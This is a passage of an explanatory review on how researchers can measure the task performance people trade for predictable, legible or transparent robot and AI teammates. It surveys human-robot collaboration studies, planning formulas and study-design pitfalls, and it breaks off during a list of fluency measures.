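# Measuring how much task performance people trade for predictable AI and robot teammates

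## What it means to trade performance for predictability

People who work alongside a robot or an AI agent often prefer a partner whose actions they can predict, even when another partner would finish sooner. For example, a robot might have to visit five points on a floor while a person prepares each point before the robot gets there. The shortest route begins at point 5. Point 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of points 1, 2 and 3 is hard to guess, so the person may well be at the wrong one when the robot arrives. A route that begins at point 1 is longer, but after that first move almost anyone would expect 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, built both kinds of robot and had people work with them, though their participants prepared only the last three points.

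Someone who picks the second robot may be giving up time, or may be giving up nothing if well-prepared points save more time than the longer route adds. Researchers have to distinguish these cases to measure the preference, and most existing evidence doesn't let them. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) identifies a gap in the literature on how far people will accept worse results for a working experience they prefer. It also notes that little is known about people's preference for predictability beyond what surveys report.

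### Predictability, legibility and transparency

Predictability is how well a person can foresee a partner's next actions from what they know of the task and have seen so far. Legibility is how quickly the partner's movements reveal its goal. Roboticists often described legibility as an effect of predictability. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated the two by whether the observer reasons from the goal to the path or from the path to the goal. A predictable path matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, while a legible path lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

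Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable to a person who already knows the target. Someone who doesn't know the target learns little from this motion until the hand is close, because the straight paths to the two cups nearly coincide at the start. Swinging wide to the right is more legible, meaning that it reveals the target sooner, but it departs from the path the first person expected. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can contradict each other. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggerating the motion increased legibility as long as it stayed within a set distance of what people expected. Beyond that distance, the motion confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

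For tasks made of separate steps, Fisac and colleagues wrote both ideas as probabilities. Let S be the starting state, G the goal and a₁, …, a_T the full sequence of actions, of which the person has seen the first t. Then:

- legibility is P(G | S, a₁, …, a_t), the probability that the person assigns to the true goal;
- predictability is P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t), the probability that the person correctly infers the remaining actions.

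In the five-point task, the person already knows that the goal is to visit all five points, so legible motion has nothing to reveal. Only the order of the stops is uncertain. Before the robot has moved (t = 0), the shortest route is the easiest to guess, because people expect a robot to save distance. The longer route becomes easier to guess only after the person has seen the first stop. It therefore makes little sense to call a partner predictable without saying to whom and after how much observation. Definitions also differ in how far ahead the person must be able to predict. Fisac and colleagues require the whole remainder of the plan, while the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) requires only the next few actions.

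Being predictable is also different from being unsurprising. The longer route starts with a move that looks odd, but the rest is easy to predict. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) calls behaviour "explicable" when it meets the observer's expectations, and uses small grid puzzles to show that behaviour can be explicable or predictable without being both. When several equally short routes lead to a known goal, for example, all are explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the agent will take.

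The third term, transparency, is how far a partner's behaviour or display reveals its hidden state, such as its capability or settings. A partner that reveals little of this is opaque. Chakraborti and colleagues found overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings across the planning literature, with some authors using "transparency" for what others call legibility. The distinction between transparency and predictability matters because a partner can be both predictable and opaque. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) study a robot that is either "capable", meaning it can reach any block on a table, or "confused", meaning it can reach only the near ones. The person cannot see which kind is present. In some situations, the best policy for both kinds is to go for the near block every time. A person who has watched the robot do this can predict each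 reach but still doesn't know whether it can reach the other blocks.

An AI partner can also be hard to predict even when people can see its settings. In one experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, people played a cooking game with an AI partner whose settings stayed on the screen throughout the round. A player might see that the partner was encouraged both to deliver dishes and to put onions in the pot, but could not tell from this which job it would do next. McDonald and Gonzalez reason that a partner encouraged to do one job and discouraged from doing the other should be easier to predict, since it favours one job.

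### Two reasons for wanting a predictable partner

One reason is that a person who can foresee a partner's actions can plan around them, which helps the team do better. This is the instrumental value of predictability, and an experiment on software updates shows how large it can be. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to sort objects into defective and sound with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead use a perfect method that earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. A worker who had learned the rule could use the perfect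 method on those objects and accept Marvin's advice on the rest, earning an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents an object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers received a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For a worker who knows exactly where the errors fall, the extra accuracy raises average earnings by only 0.2 cents an object, to 3.4 cents (0.85 × 4). A worker who has lost track of the errors can lose far more than that from the change. Workers whose new Marvin erred in unfamiliar places scored lower than those who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn the errors again. A worker who asked for the old Marvin back could therefore have reasonably expected to earn more, at least in the short run. Predicting mistakes in advice is not quite the same as predicting actions, but the lesson applies to both.

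People may also prefer a predictable partner even if they would earn the same with either one, because they dislike being left guessing or find it tiring to keep watch on a partner that could do anything. The residual preference is the preference for the predictable partner that remains when expected performance is the same with both.

A little notation makes clear when a choice is evidence of it. Let E be the expected team score with the efficient partner, the one built to maximise score or minimise time, and let P be the expected team score with the predictable one. Let r be the residual preference, in the same units as the score. A person who cares about both things picks the predictable partner when

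P + r > E.

If P is larger than E, the person would pick the predictable partner even if r were zero, so the choice is no evidence of a residual preference. If P and E are equal, the choice suggests that r is positive, but the person gives up no performance, so it gives little indication of how large r is. The choice gives a lower bound on r only when P is smaller than E, in which case r must be larger than E − P. Suppose a team finishes 20 parts an hour with the efficient partner and 18 with the predictable one. A person who knows this and still chooses the predictable partner gives up two parts an hour, so they must value its predictability, apart from any help it gives the team, at more than that. With choices at several different gaps between E and P, a researcher could calculate an exchange rate, the units of performance a person would give up for a stated gain in predictability.

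The words "who knows this" matter because E and P have to be the scores that the person expects when choosing. Someone who picks the predictable partner because they wrongly believe it scores higher has not sacrificed performance in this sense, even though the log records a loss.

Economists have faced a similar problem in studying control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) tested whether people value the right to decide for its own sake, apart from the results it brings. A participant in the role of "principal" could keep the right to choose a project and the effort put into it, or hand that right to an agent. Each principal named the lowest agent effort at which she would delegate, because a simple count of who delegated would also have reflected principals' private beliefs about what the agent would do. At that minimum effort, she is indifferent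 between keeping control and delegating, and each option is a lottery with definite odds and payoffs. Later the same people put a cash value on the two lotteries, with no mention of who had decided what. If control mattered only for its results, the two values should have matched. On average, participants valued the lotteries from delegating 16.7% more, so they had demanded a premium of about that size before giving up control. The result held across ten sets of payoffs. The study concerns control rather than predictability, but it is a good model for measuring a sacrifice because it measures the instrumental value of each option separately and treats the remaining difference as the value of control itself.

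### Whose score falls

"Performance" can mean the partner's own score, the person's score or the team score, and a loss in one may be a gain in another. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people played a game called Coins with AI agents. Each player has a colour and earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An agent that takes one of the person's coins therefore gains 1 point but leaves the pair 1 point worse off. During training, the selfish agents gathered more coins than the prosocial ones, but their combined score stayed near zero. A person who turns down a selfish agent is therefore rejecting the better coin collector but not giving up any points.

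The same study shows how easy it is to read too much into people's choice of agent. The researchers made some agents clumsy by overriding about half of their moves at random. Between the two selfish agents, people preferred the clumsy one, even though it must have been harder to predict. They probably preferred it because a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer coins, not because they liked unpredictability.

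Work on AI advisers needs the same care, because "sacrifice" there often refers only to the adviser's performance. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue that "predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy". They base this on simulated users who accept advice when the AI's confidence is high enough (75% in the main setting) and otherwise solve the problem alone, with a penalty. On hospital records used to predict deaths, training a simple model to benefit the team lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised expected team utility from 0.694 to 0.760. But on the paper's other measure, which counts the rewards for actual right and wrong decisions, team utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reported team accuracy up to 9% higher than with a standard AI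 tuned for its own accuracy, using components that were each less accurate than the standard model. Results like these are good arguments for building better teammates, but they don't show what people would give up, because the team gains.

The cleanest way to measure how much performance a person sacrifices is to use a task that gives the person and their partner the same reward. In the cooking game, for example, both earn a point for every dish served, so the person's score is also the team's score and neither can gain at the other's expense.

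### What a study needs before it can report a size

A study needs two partners that differ in predictability, and evidence that participants noticed the difference. The designer's intention is not enough. In the five-point task, for example, the robot built to be clear after one move is harder to guess before any move. A manipulation check provides this evidence by testing whether participants could predict one partner's actions better than the other's.

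To measure this trade, a study needs a difference in team score between working with the predictable teammate and working with a less predictable but better-performing one. The size of this gap must be known, and participants must be aware of it through instruction or experience. Without a gap, participants give up no performance by choosing the predictable teammate. If they are unaware of the gap, researchers can't tell whether they gave up performance deliberately or by mistake.

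Studying this trade requires people's stated or revealed preferences. A stated preference is a rating, ranking or answer that has no consequence for the person who gives it. Researchers infer a revealed preference from a choice that decides whom the person works with next, usually with pay at stake. Ratings can show that people like a predictable partner, but testing whether they will give up performance for one requires a choice with consequences. McKee and colleagues collected both kinds of preference. In two studies, people said which of two agents they preferred, and in a third they chose whether to play another paid round with the same agent or alone.

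Finally, a study of this trade-off needs to check for other explanations, since a predictable partner usually differs in other ways too. It may seem friendlier or more skilled, and those impressions can affect people's preferences more than its actual performance does. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) asked observers which teams of robots they preferred and compared the answers with how warm and competent the robots seemed and how fast they finished. On a standardised scale, perceived competence had a weight of 0.92, perceived warmth 0.74 and actual task performance 0.12. If a longer, tidier route makes a robot look competent, people may choose the robot for that reason, and a researcher who measured only the route and the choice would attribute the whole effect to predictability.

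## Building an efficient partner and a clearer one, and comparing them

The efficient partner for the five-point task is easy to build because a planner can search for the shortest route. Fisac and colleagues built the predictable partner with a planner that searches for the route whose later stops people can most easily guess from the first ones.

### Planning a route that people can guess

The planner maximises what Fisac and colleagues call t-predictability, the chance that someone who has seen the first t actions guesses the rest. A robot that plans for someone who has seen one stop is "1-predictable", and one that plans for someone who has seen two is "2-predictable". The efficient robot is "0-predictable", since people who have seen no stops expect the shortest route.

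To calculate these probabilities, the planner needs a model of what people expect. Fisac and colleagues assume that people expect the robot to be roughly efficient, so the probability they give to a plan a falls as its cost c(a) rises:

P(a) ∝ exp(−βc(a)).

In the five-point task, the cost is the distance travelled. β measures how strongly people expect efficiency. At β = 0 they would find every plan equally likely, and at a very high β they would expect only the lowest-cost one. Once the observer has seen the first t actions of a plan, its t-predictability is exp(−β × the cost of its remaining actions), divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible way of finishing from that point.

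Suppose that β = 1 and that a robot can start with move A or move B, each of which leaves three ways to finish:

| First move | Cost of first move | Costs of the three finishes | Weights relative to the cheapest | Chance of guessing the cheapest | Total cost of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10, 10.5, 13 | 1, 0.607, 0.050 | 0.60 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 11, 15, 16 | 1, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.98 | 14 |

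After A, the best finish is only half a unit shorter than the next, so the probability that people guess it is just 1 ÷ (1 + 0.607 + 0.050) = 0.60. After B, the best finish is four units shorter than the next, and people will almost always guess it. The efficient robot starts with A and travels 12 units, while the 1-predictable robot starts with B and travels 14.

The cost of the first move does not affect the 1-predictable robot's choice. The observer has already seen that move, so its cost cancels out of the fraction, and the robot would start with B even if the move cost 30 units instead of 3. The planner therefore puts no limit on how much efficiency the robot gives up. A researcher who wants a performance gap of a particular size has to create it another way, such as by choosing suitable layouts.

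The advantage of B also depends on when people guess and on the value of β. Before the robot has moved, all six plans are possible, and the model gives a probability of 0.56 to the best plan through A and only 0.08 to the best plan through B. With β at 0.1, the chance of guessing the finish would be 0.37 after A and 0.44 after B. With β at 10, both would be above 0.99. Fisac and colleagues set β to 1 before they collected any data. They expect the right value to be lower in harder tasks and suggest estimating it from people's guesses.

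People's idea of cost may also differ from the planner's. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that this kind of model usually assumes the person and robot share a cost, although people need not reproduce the robot's calculation in their heads. It proposes estimating what people find predictable from the movements they demonstrate, and from when they correct a robot or let it carry on.

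### Can people guess the routes?

Fisac and colleagues first tested the planner online. They recruited 242 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 42 who failed attention checks. The other 200 watched a 0-predictable, a 1-predictable and a 2-predictable robot visit five or six targets on a screen. The robot paused after zero, one or two stops, depending on the participant's group, and the participant clicked the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each person did this for 15 layouts with each robot.

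The planner worked largely as intended. People who had seen no stops guessed the efficient robot's route best, and people who had seen one stop guessed the 1-predictable robot's route best. After two stops, people did best with the 2-predictable robot, but its small lead over the 1-predictable robot could be due to chance. The model's predicted probability of a correct guess correlated at 0.87 with the proportion of people who guessed correctly. This is good evidence that researchers can use the model to decide which routes to test.

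The researchers generated 270 layouts at random, kept 176 that met conditions such as the three robots all taking different routes, and used the 15 with the largest predicted gains in predictability. The 1-predictable robot would probably have had a smaller advantage on an average layout.

After every ninth trial, participants said which robot they preferred. Those who had seen no stops chose the efficient robot, and those who had seen one chose the 1-predictable robot. Those who had seen two liked the 1-predictable and 2-predictable robots about equally, and both more than the efficient one. Some of them complained that the 2-predictable robot's opening moves were "misleading" or had "weird starting points". People who had seen fewer than two stops were much harsher, and one wrote that the robot seemed to be trying to trip them up. A robot can therefore annoy people with the beginning of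 its plan even if the end is very easy to guess. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a planner would do best to weigh predictability at several points in the plan instead of only one.

These preferences provide little evidence of how much performance people would trade for predictability, because the participants' only task was to guess the robot's route. A longer route had no downside for them, and a predictable one improved their performance.

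### Working with the predictable robot in person

In the in-person experiment, people had to act on their guesses. Fourteen people from the Berkeley community used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot while a larger robot drove itself to five points projected on the floor. In the researchers' story, the points were power sources that the large robot was switching off. Participants had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth points before the large robot got there. If it reached a point with an active sensor, the trial ended in failure.

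Each participant did four trials with the efficient robot and four with the 1-predictable robot, and half started with the predictable one. The researchers used four layouts from the online study and deliberately included some where online participants had guessed the efficient robot's route better. This made the choice of layouts fairer than in the online study.

People completed more trials with the predictable robot and more often jammed the sensors in the right order. They also rated it an average of 0.87 points better in a questionnaire about the collaboration, and 12 of the 14 said they preferred to collaborate with it.

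This result doesn't show people sacrificing performance for predictability, though the claim that they will often rests on this kind of evidence. The predictable robot took the longer route, but the team's task was to get through the five points without triggering a sensor, and the team did this more often with the predictable robot. In the earlier notation, P was larger than E. A person who cared only about succeeding would have made the same choice as the 12 did. They also made that choice by answering a question at the end of the session, and their answer didn't affect which partner they worked with next.

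In the invented example, whether people sacrifice performance by choosing the predictable robot over the efficient one depends on how much time a wrong guess about the route wastes. Suppose the team's score is its total time, one unit of distance takes one unit of time, and each wrong guess wastes m units. The expected time is 12 + 0.40m with the efficient robot and 14 + 0.02m with the predictable one, and the two are equal when m is about 5. If a wrong guess wastes 10 units, the team needs 16 units of time with the efficient robot and 14.2 with the predictable one, so people have good reason to choose the predictable robot even if they care only about time. If a wrong guess wastes 2 units, the times are 12.8 and 14.04, and someone who knowingly chooses the predictable robot gives up about 1.2 units. In the sensor task, a wrong guess could end the trial, so the predictable robot was likely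 to give the better team score.

### When revealing less earns more

Sagheb and colleagues found the opposite, that the team did better with a partner that revealed less. Their work concerns transparency, so the person is uncertain about the robot's type (whether it is "capable" or "confused") as well as its next move. They treat the collaboration as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Any advantage from hiding the robot's type must therefore come from the task itself.

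The game lasts T steps, and both players act at the same time in each. The robot knows its type θ. The person knows only how common each type is, and holds a belief b(θ), the probability that the robot is of that type. After seeing the robot take action a in situation s, the person updates the belief:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a | s, θ).

The person gives more weight to a type that would have been likely to take the action they saw. For every combination of situation and belief, an algorithm then finds the actions for the person and each type of robot that together maximise the expected total reward. The robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type they worked with. This happens when the best action for the team is the same for both types, without the researchers instructing the robot to hide anything.

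A small example from their paper shows how this can happen. The team starts at position 0.6 on a line from 0 to 2, with the near block at 0 and the far block at 2. Finishing at the near block earns 1 point, and finishing at the far block earns 2. In each of five steps, the person can move the team 0.2 in either direction or do nothing, and the robot moves it 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, while a confused one can push only towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. Heading for the far block whichever type of robot they have would earn 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, while heading for the near block would earn 1 point for certain. The algorithm has both types of robot go for the near block every time, so the person never finds out which one they have.

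This depends on the person learning slowly, as the simulated person does. Someone who could tell the robot's type from a single step should spend that step moving right. With a capable robot, the team would then be at 0.9 and could still reach the far block in the remaining four steps. With a confused robot, it would be at 0.7 and could still get back to the near block. The average would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, which is better than 1. But with only four steps in total, even a person and a capable robot who both headed right from the start would get no further than 1.8, so knowing the robot's type would be useless.

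Simulations by Sagheb and colleagues showed the same two influences more generally. Opacity was the best policy in more starting situations when interactions were shorter and when the simulated person learned more slowly. A robot has to use moves to reveal its type, and the team needs enough time afterwards to benefit. In very short interactions, opacity could be best even when the simulated person learned as fast as possible.

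The researchers then tested both kinds of robot with people. The opaque robot followed the policy the algorithm found best for the shared reward. For the transparent robot, they added a bonus to the reward used in planning for actions that reveal the robot's type, so it could choose an informative action even when another action would earn more task reward.

In an online study, people shared control of a simulated car in three situations: passing another car, turning and parking. At each of a drive's three steps, the person picked an action from a menu while the robot picked its own, and the car moved according to the sum of the two. The researchers recruited 44 people and analysed the 30 who passed a comprehension test and finished. Teams earned more with the opaque partner overall, and also in passing and turning separately. Participants rated how much they preferred sharing control with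 each car on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings did not differ significantly. Most people were close to neutral, so the averages were not hiding two groups with strong opposite views.

In the second study, 13 people built towers with a robot arm. The person added a block, then the robot added one, until the tower had six. The team gained 0.5 points when both picked the same kind of block, lost 0.5 when they picked different ones, and gained 0.1 for each taller block. Participants saw their score on a monitor and could earn a 50-cent bonus for each tower that scored high enough. After every tower, they said which type of robot they thought they had worked with. They were right in 75% of the transparent trials and 48% of the opaque ones, about what they would get by guessing. Again, people earned more with the opaque robot and showed no clear preference between the two.

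The lack of a significant difference in preference is weak evidence that people were indifferent between the two robots, because a study with 13 people can easily miss a real preference. Their answers also had no effect on which robot they worked with next. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the opaque robot for the higher reward and the transparent one for showing what it could do, with the two effects cancelling out. If so, transparency would have made up for the lower score, and the difference in score would be close to an indifference point, the performance loss at which people are equally likely to choose either partner.

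A more basic problem is that the opaque robot may have been the more predictable one. It chose the same block whatever its type, while the transparent robot's choice depended on a type that the person had to work out. The person moved first, so they had to predict the robot's choice to match it. A match scored a full point more than a mismatch, as much as the team would gain from ten taller blocks. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that the opaque robot's consistency may have helped people anticipate it. They tested whether people could identify the type, which confirms that the robots differed in transparency, but they didn't ask people to predict the next block. Teams scored higher with the opaque robot, so if it was also easier to predict, people didn't have to trade performance for predictability.

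### Robot arms that show where they are going

In experiments with robot arms, the clearer partner is usually the more legible one, which takes a longer path to show its target early. These studies therefore compare legibility with efficiency. They are also relevant to predictability, because someone who can tell early which object the arm will reach for can also predict the rest of its movement.

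Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. People could start early if they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot:

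- the functional arm reached the cup without hitting anything, but often by a strange, winding path;
- the predictable arm reached directly for the cup;
- the legible arm exaggerated its movement towards one side.

The third order was the main test because the robot had to choose between two cups that stood close together. People identified the cup 33% sooner with the legible arm than with the predictable one, and took longest with the functional arm. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible arm. The gain in total task time was smaller and not statistically significant, partly because some participants who had guessed early looked back at the robot to make sure. Because an improvement in one part of a collaboration can largely disappear by the end of the task, researchers have to measure the team's final result as well as how smoothly the team worked together.

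The legible arm again required no sacrifice in performance, because the researchers gave all the reaches the same duration and its longer path took no extra time. This suited their aim of measuring how quickly people understood the movement, but a study of trade-offs needs legibility to reduce performance. The functional arm was also a poor example of an efficient partner. Its planner produces a different path each time, and the researchers generated a few and used the least legible, to show how such motion can mislead people. Participants said the arm seemed to be searching, or that it had tricked them. A comparison with such an arm would provide little evidence about whether people would reject a well-designed efficient partner.

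A more recent experiment does include a cost. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied an assistive arm that a person steers with a game controller while the robot guesses the target and helps. A standard arm helps by the shortest path. If two objects stand in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell which one the robot has in mind and keeps steering to be safe. The legible arm chooses each small movement a to maximise

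λL(a) + Q(a),

where Q is higher the closer the movement brings the arm to the target. L measures how much more likely the movement would be from a person steering towards that target than from a person steering towards the most plausible alternative. The weight λ sets how much progress the arm will give up for clarity. At λ = 0 it behaves like the standard arm. Unlike the t-predictable planner, which ignores the cost of its opening moves, this one lets a researcher vary the sacrifice gradually.

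Fifteen people used the physical arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart, five times with λ = 0 and five times with λ = 1, in random order. The average reach took 12% longer with the legible arm (11.13 seconds against 9.91), but people moved the controller 27% less. On ten-point scales, they also rated the legible arm's behaviour more intuitive (8.25 against 5.08) and the collaboration better (8.17 against 5.28).

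This experiment comes closer to a sacrifice than the other robot experiments, because the team was slower with the clearer partner. Liu and colleagues conclude that users prefer a system that takes 11 seconds with little effort to one that takes 10 seconds and needs constant attention. But participants rated the arms without ever choosing between them. They weren't told about the time difference, which was a little over a second, and may not have noticed it. The legible arm also saved them work, so some of them may have liked it for that reason and not because they could tell where it was going. A researcher could separate these explanations by telling people how long each arm takes and letting them choose which one to use next, with a penalty for slow reaches.

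Liu and colleagues compared λ = 0, 5 and 10 in a simulation with 20 other participants and found that more clarity isn't always better. Ratings of intuitiveness rose with λ, from 3.90 to 6.70 to 8.35, but ratings of the collaboration levelled off, at 4.25, 7.00 and 6.95. Some people found the clearest version too assertive. A researcher who compared only λ = 0 with λ = 10 would have missed the levelling off, so it is useful to build several versions of the clearer partner.

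### Separating clarity from everything else

In all of these pairs, clarity and performance change together. Varying them independently can show how much each matters. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes a study that did this. People supervised a robot as it placed shapes in holes, and they could correct it. The robot was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of trials, and its movements were predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, which gave six combinations with ten people in each. This design can show whether clarity matters as much with an incompetent robot as with a competent one. But because each participant met only one robot, it can't show which robot a person would pick. Testing that would require the same people to work with at least two of the robots, such as a competent but misleading one and a clear one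 that fails more often.

Even small changes to a robot's movement can help people for reasons that have little to do with predictability. Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, used virtual reality to change one feature of a robot's movement at a time. Participants used a hand-held grabber to take a small peg from a virtual arm. They did better when the arm's movement revealed earlier what angle they would have to grab the peg from, which is a benefit of predictability. They also did better when the arm moved smoothly, but mostly, it seemed, because it slowed down just before the pickup. If one partner in a study moves more smoothly than the other, people may therefore prefer it because a slow-moving peg is easier to grab.

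The most closely matched pair comes from the cooking game. McDonald and Gonzalez compared an AI partner whose settings appeared on the screen with one whose settings were hidden. Both used the same trained policy with randomly assigned settings, so the partners differed only in what the person knew about them. In ratings from 116 people, controlling for score, displaying the settings raised the partner's perceived predictability by 1.76 steps on a 21-step scale. It had no significant effect on how effective or enjoyable people found the partner. The lack of a significant effect on enjoyment counts against a large residual preference for predictability in this game. However, these are ratings, and seeing a partner's settings may not have helped people much to predict its next move.

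### Checking the pair before the main study

These experiments suggest that the partners people choose between should look the same, move at the same speed and be described in neutral terms. Fisac and colleagues gave their online robots different colours so that people could tell them apart, but varied which colour went with which planner. If the clearer arm has a longer path and both arms must finish together, it has to move faster, and people might react to that. Liu and colleagues put the same speed limit on both arms and let the longer path take longer. This is better for measuring a sacrifice because the extra time comes from the path itself. Dragan and colleagues told participants that they were testing three "programs", which is more neutral than the "personalities" of the sensor task.

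The order of the partners should be counterbalanced, with equal numbers of participants meeting them in each possible order, because people improve with practice and can learn things about the task that have nothing to do with the partner. In the tea experiment, the robot fetched the cups in the same order in all three test rounds. One participant noticed this and then identified the cup almost immediately with the functional arm, which came last. Practice rounds can also favour one partner. The tea robot used its predictable motion during practice so that people would expect it. How long people work with each partner also matters, since unfamiliar behaviour can become predictable with experience.

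The manipulation check needs more than ratings of how predictable each partner seemed. In the tea experiment, participants rated the legible arm as at least as predictable as the arm built to match their expectations, and their ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91. Dragan and colleagues concluded that people had rationalised, feeling that they would have expected whichever motion was easier to work with. When the researchers asked 16 people online to think about how the arm would move and then choose between videos, without having to coordinate with it, about 70% of the choices went to the predictable motion. The cooking game has a similar problem. Each extra dish the team delivered was associated with a rise of 0.90 steps in rated predictability, so two more dishes went with about as large a rise as showing the partner's settings on the screen. Some partners may have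 scored well because people could predict them, but the ratings alone can't distinguish this from people rating partners as predictable because they scored well.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) offers a more carefully tested questionnaire. The researchers used expert input and interviews to reduce 60 candidate questions to six, then validated the result with 200 people who worked with a shape classifier. In another study of 200 people, they examined how scores on the scale relate to whether users correctly predict what the system will do. A scale like this can show whether people feel they can predict a partner's behavior, which may influence their choice as much as whether they actually can. It should be used alongside a direct test of how well they predict it.

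The direct test is to stop the partner partway and ask people what it will do next. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues paused each trial at the halfway point and asked which object the robot was heading for. People were right in 54% of trials with the standard version, barely better than chance, and in 96% and 99% with the two legible versions. The researchers then collected ratings in separate trials without pauses, so that the questions didn't interrupt the experience people were rating. They didn't pause the physical arm because stopping it midway could have been unsafe. In such cases, researchers can infer people's predictions from their actions, as Fisac and colleagues did from the order in which participants jammed the sensors. The question has to match the property under study. Asking whether a robot is capable or confused tests transparency, while asking which block it will pick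 next tests predictability.

Finally, the researcher has to measure the performance gap with people, because the planner's cost function can predict it poorly. In the sensor task, the longer route led to more successes, and in the tea task, an arm that people understood a third sooner barely shortened the whole order. In a pilot study, participants can complete the task with each partner after some practice, and the researcher can compare the team scores. If the team does better with the clearer partner, the researcher can reduce the penalty for mistakes, increase the penalty for distance or time, or pick different layouts until the efficient partner reliably scores higher.

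## Scoring the team: results, time and fluency

Researchers must decide what counts as performance before a pilot study can measure the performance gap. The simplest choice is the quantity the study pays participants to increase, such as dishes served in the cooking game. Many robot tasks have no such count. When a person and a robot carry something across a room, researchers could measure whether they get there, how long they take, or whether they hit things on the way. The partner that does best on one of these measures can do worst on another.

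### Success, time and errors

*Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) shows that completion time alone can be misleading. In the experiment, 24 people each carried a light wooden stick with a wheeled robot holding the other end. The person and robot had to pass an obstacle in the middle of the floor on the same side, without discussing which.

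Each person did three trials with each of three versions of the robot. The first predicted the stick's path from human demonstrations and followed the prediction. The second planned its own way to the goal around the obstacle. The third did the same but also tried to make clear which side it would take. If p is the probability that the team will pass on the left, its planner added a cost proportional to the entropy,

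−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest when both sides are equally likely and falls to zero when one is certain. This robot therefore swung wide early on, which took a longer path but settled the question sooner.

| Version of the robot | Success rate | Average time of successful trials | Rated fluency (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows predicted path | 51.4% | 24.98 s | 3.67 |
| Plans for the goal only | 88.9% | 28.86 s | 4.64 |
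| Also makes its side clear | 98.6% | 28.54 s | 5.73 |

The first robot's teams were about 3.6 seconds faster than the third's, but they failed in almost half their trials. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the team then has to start again, the average time per delivered stick is 24.98 ÷ 0.514 = 48.6 seconds with the first robot and 28.54 ÷ 0.986 = 28.9 seconds with the third. Under that assumption, someone who prefers the third robot saves almost 20 seconds per stick instead of giving up 3.6. Participants called the first robot "unpredictable" and "indecisive", but its failures were reason enough to want a different partner, even for someone who didn't value predictability for its own sake.

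Averaging only the successful trials probably made the first robot's times look better, since its teams succeeded when both partners happened to choose the same side. Including the failures can mislead too, because a team that crashes early has a very short trial. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) includes unsuccessful trials in its time totals and warns that a lower total doesn't establish greater efficiency. Researchers should report the success rate next to the time, whichever trials they average. A study of trade-offs should ideally combine the two in a rule that participants know in advance, such as a payment for each stick delivered within ten minutes.

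Errors that don't end a trial need to be recorded separately. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) measured overblending as well as completion time in a blending task, varying whether a person or a robot controlled position and force. Teams overblended more when the robot controlled position and the person controlled force than when the roles were reversed. They were fastest when the robot controlled both, but people gave the highest ratings for usefulness and engagement when they controlled position themselves.

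The researcher also has to decide when to stop the clock. In *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025), 58 people assembled pipes with a robot arm that fetched some of the pieces. For half of them, the robot also made small talk. This group took longer to finish but spent about as much time working as the others, and reported more rapport with the robot. The clock ran until the participant pressed a red button, and 73% of those with the talkative robot kept chatting after they had asked for the last piece. Stopping the clock when the last piece was in place might have removed some of the apparent loss in performance.

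### Four measures of timing

Completion time doesn't reveal how the person spent that time. Someone may have worked steadily or may have kept stopping to see what the robot would do. In 2019, Hoffman brought together four measures of fluency, which Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, describe as human idle time, robot idle time, concurrent activity and functional delay. Researchers often express them as shares of the total task time, as in *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019). Let T be the total time, H the time for which the person is active, R the time for which the robot is active, and B the time for which both are. Then:

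- human idle time is (T − H) ÷ T;
- robot idle time is (T − R) ÷ T;
- concurrent activity is B ÷ T;
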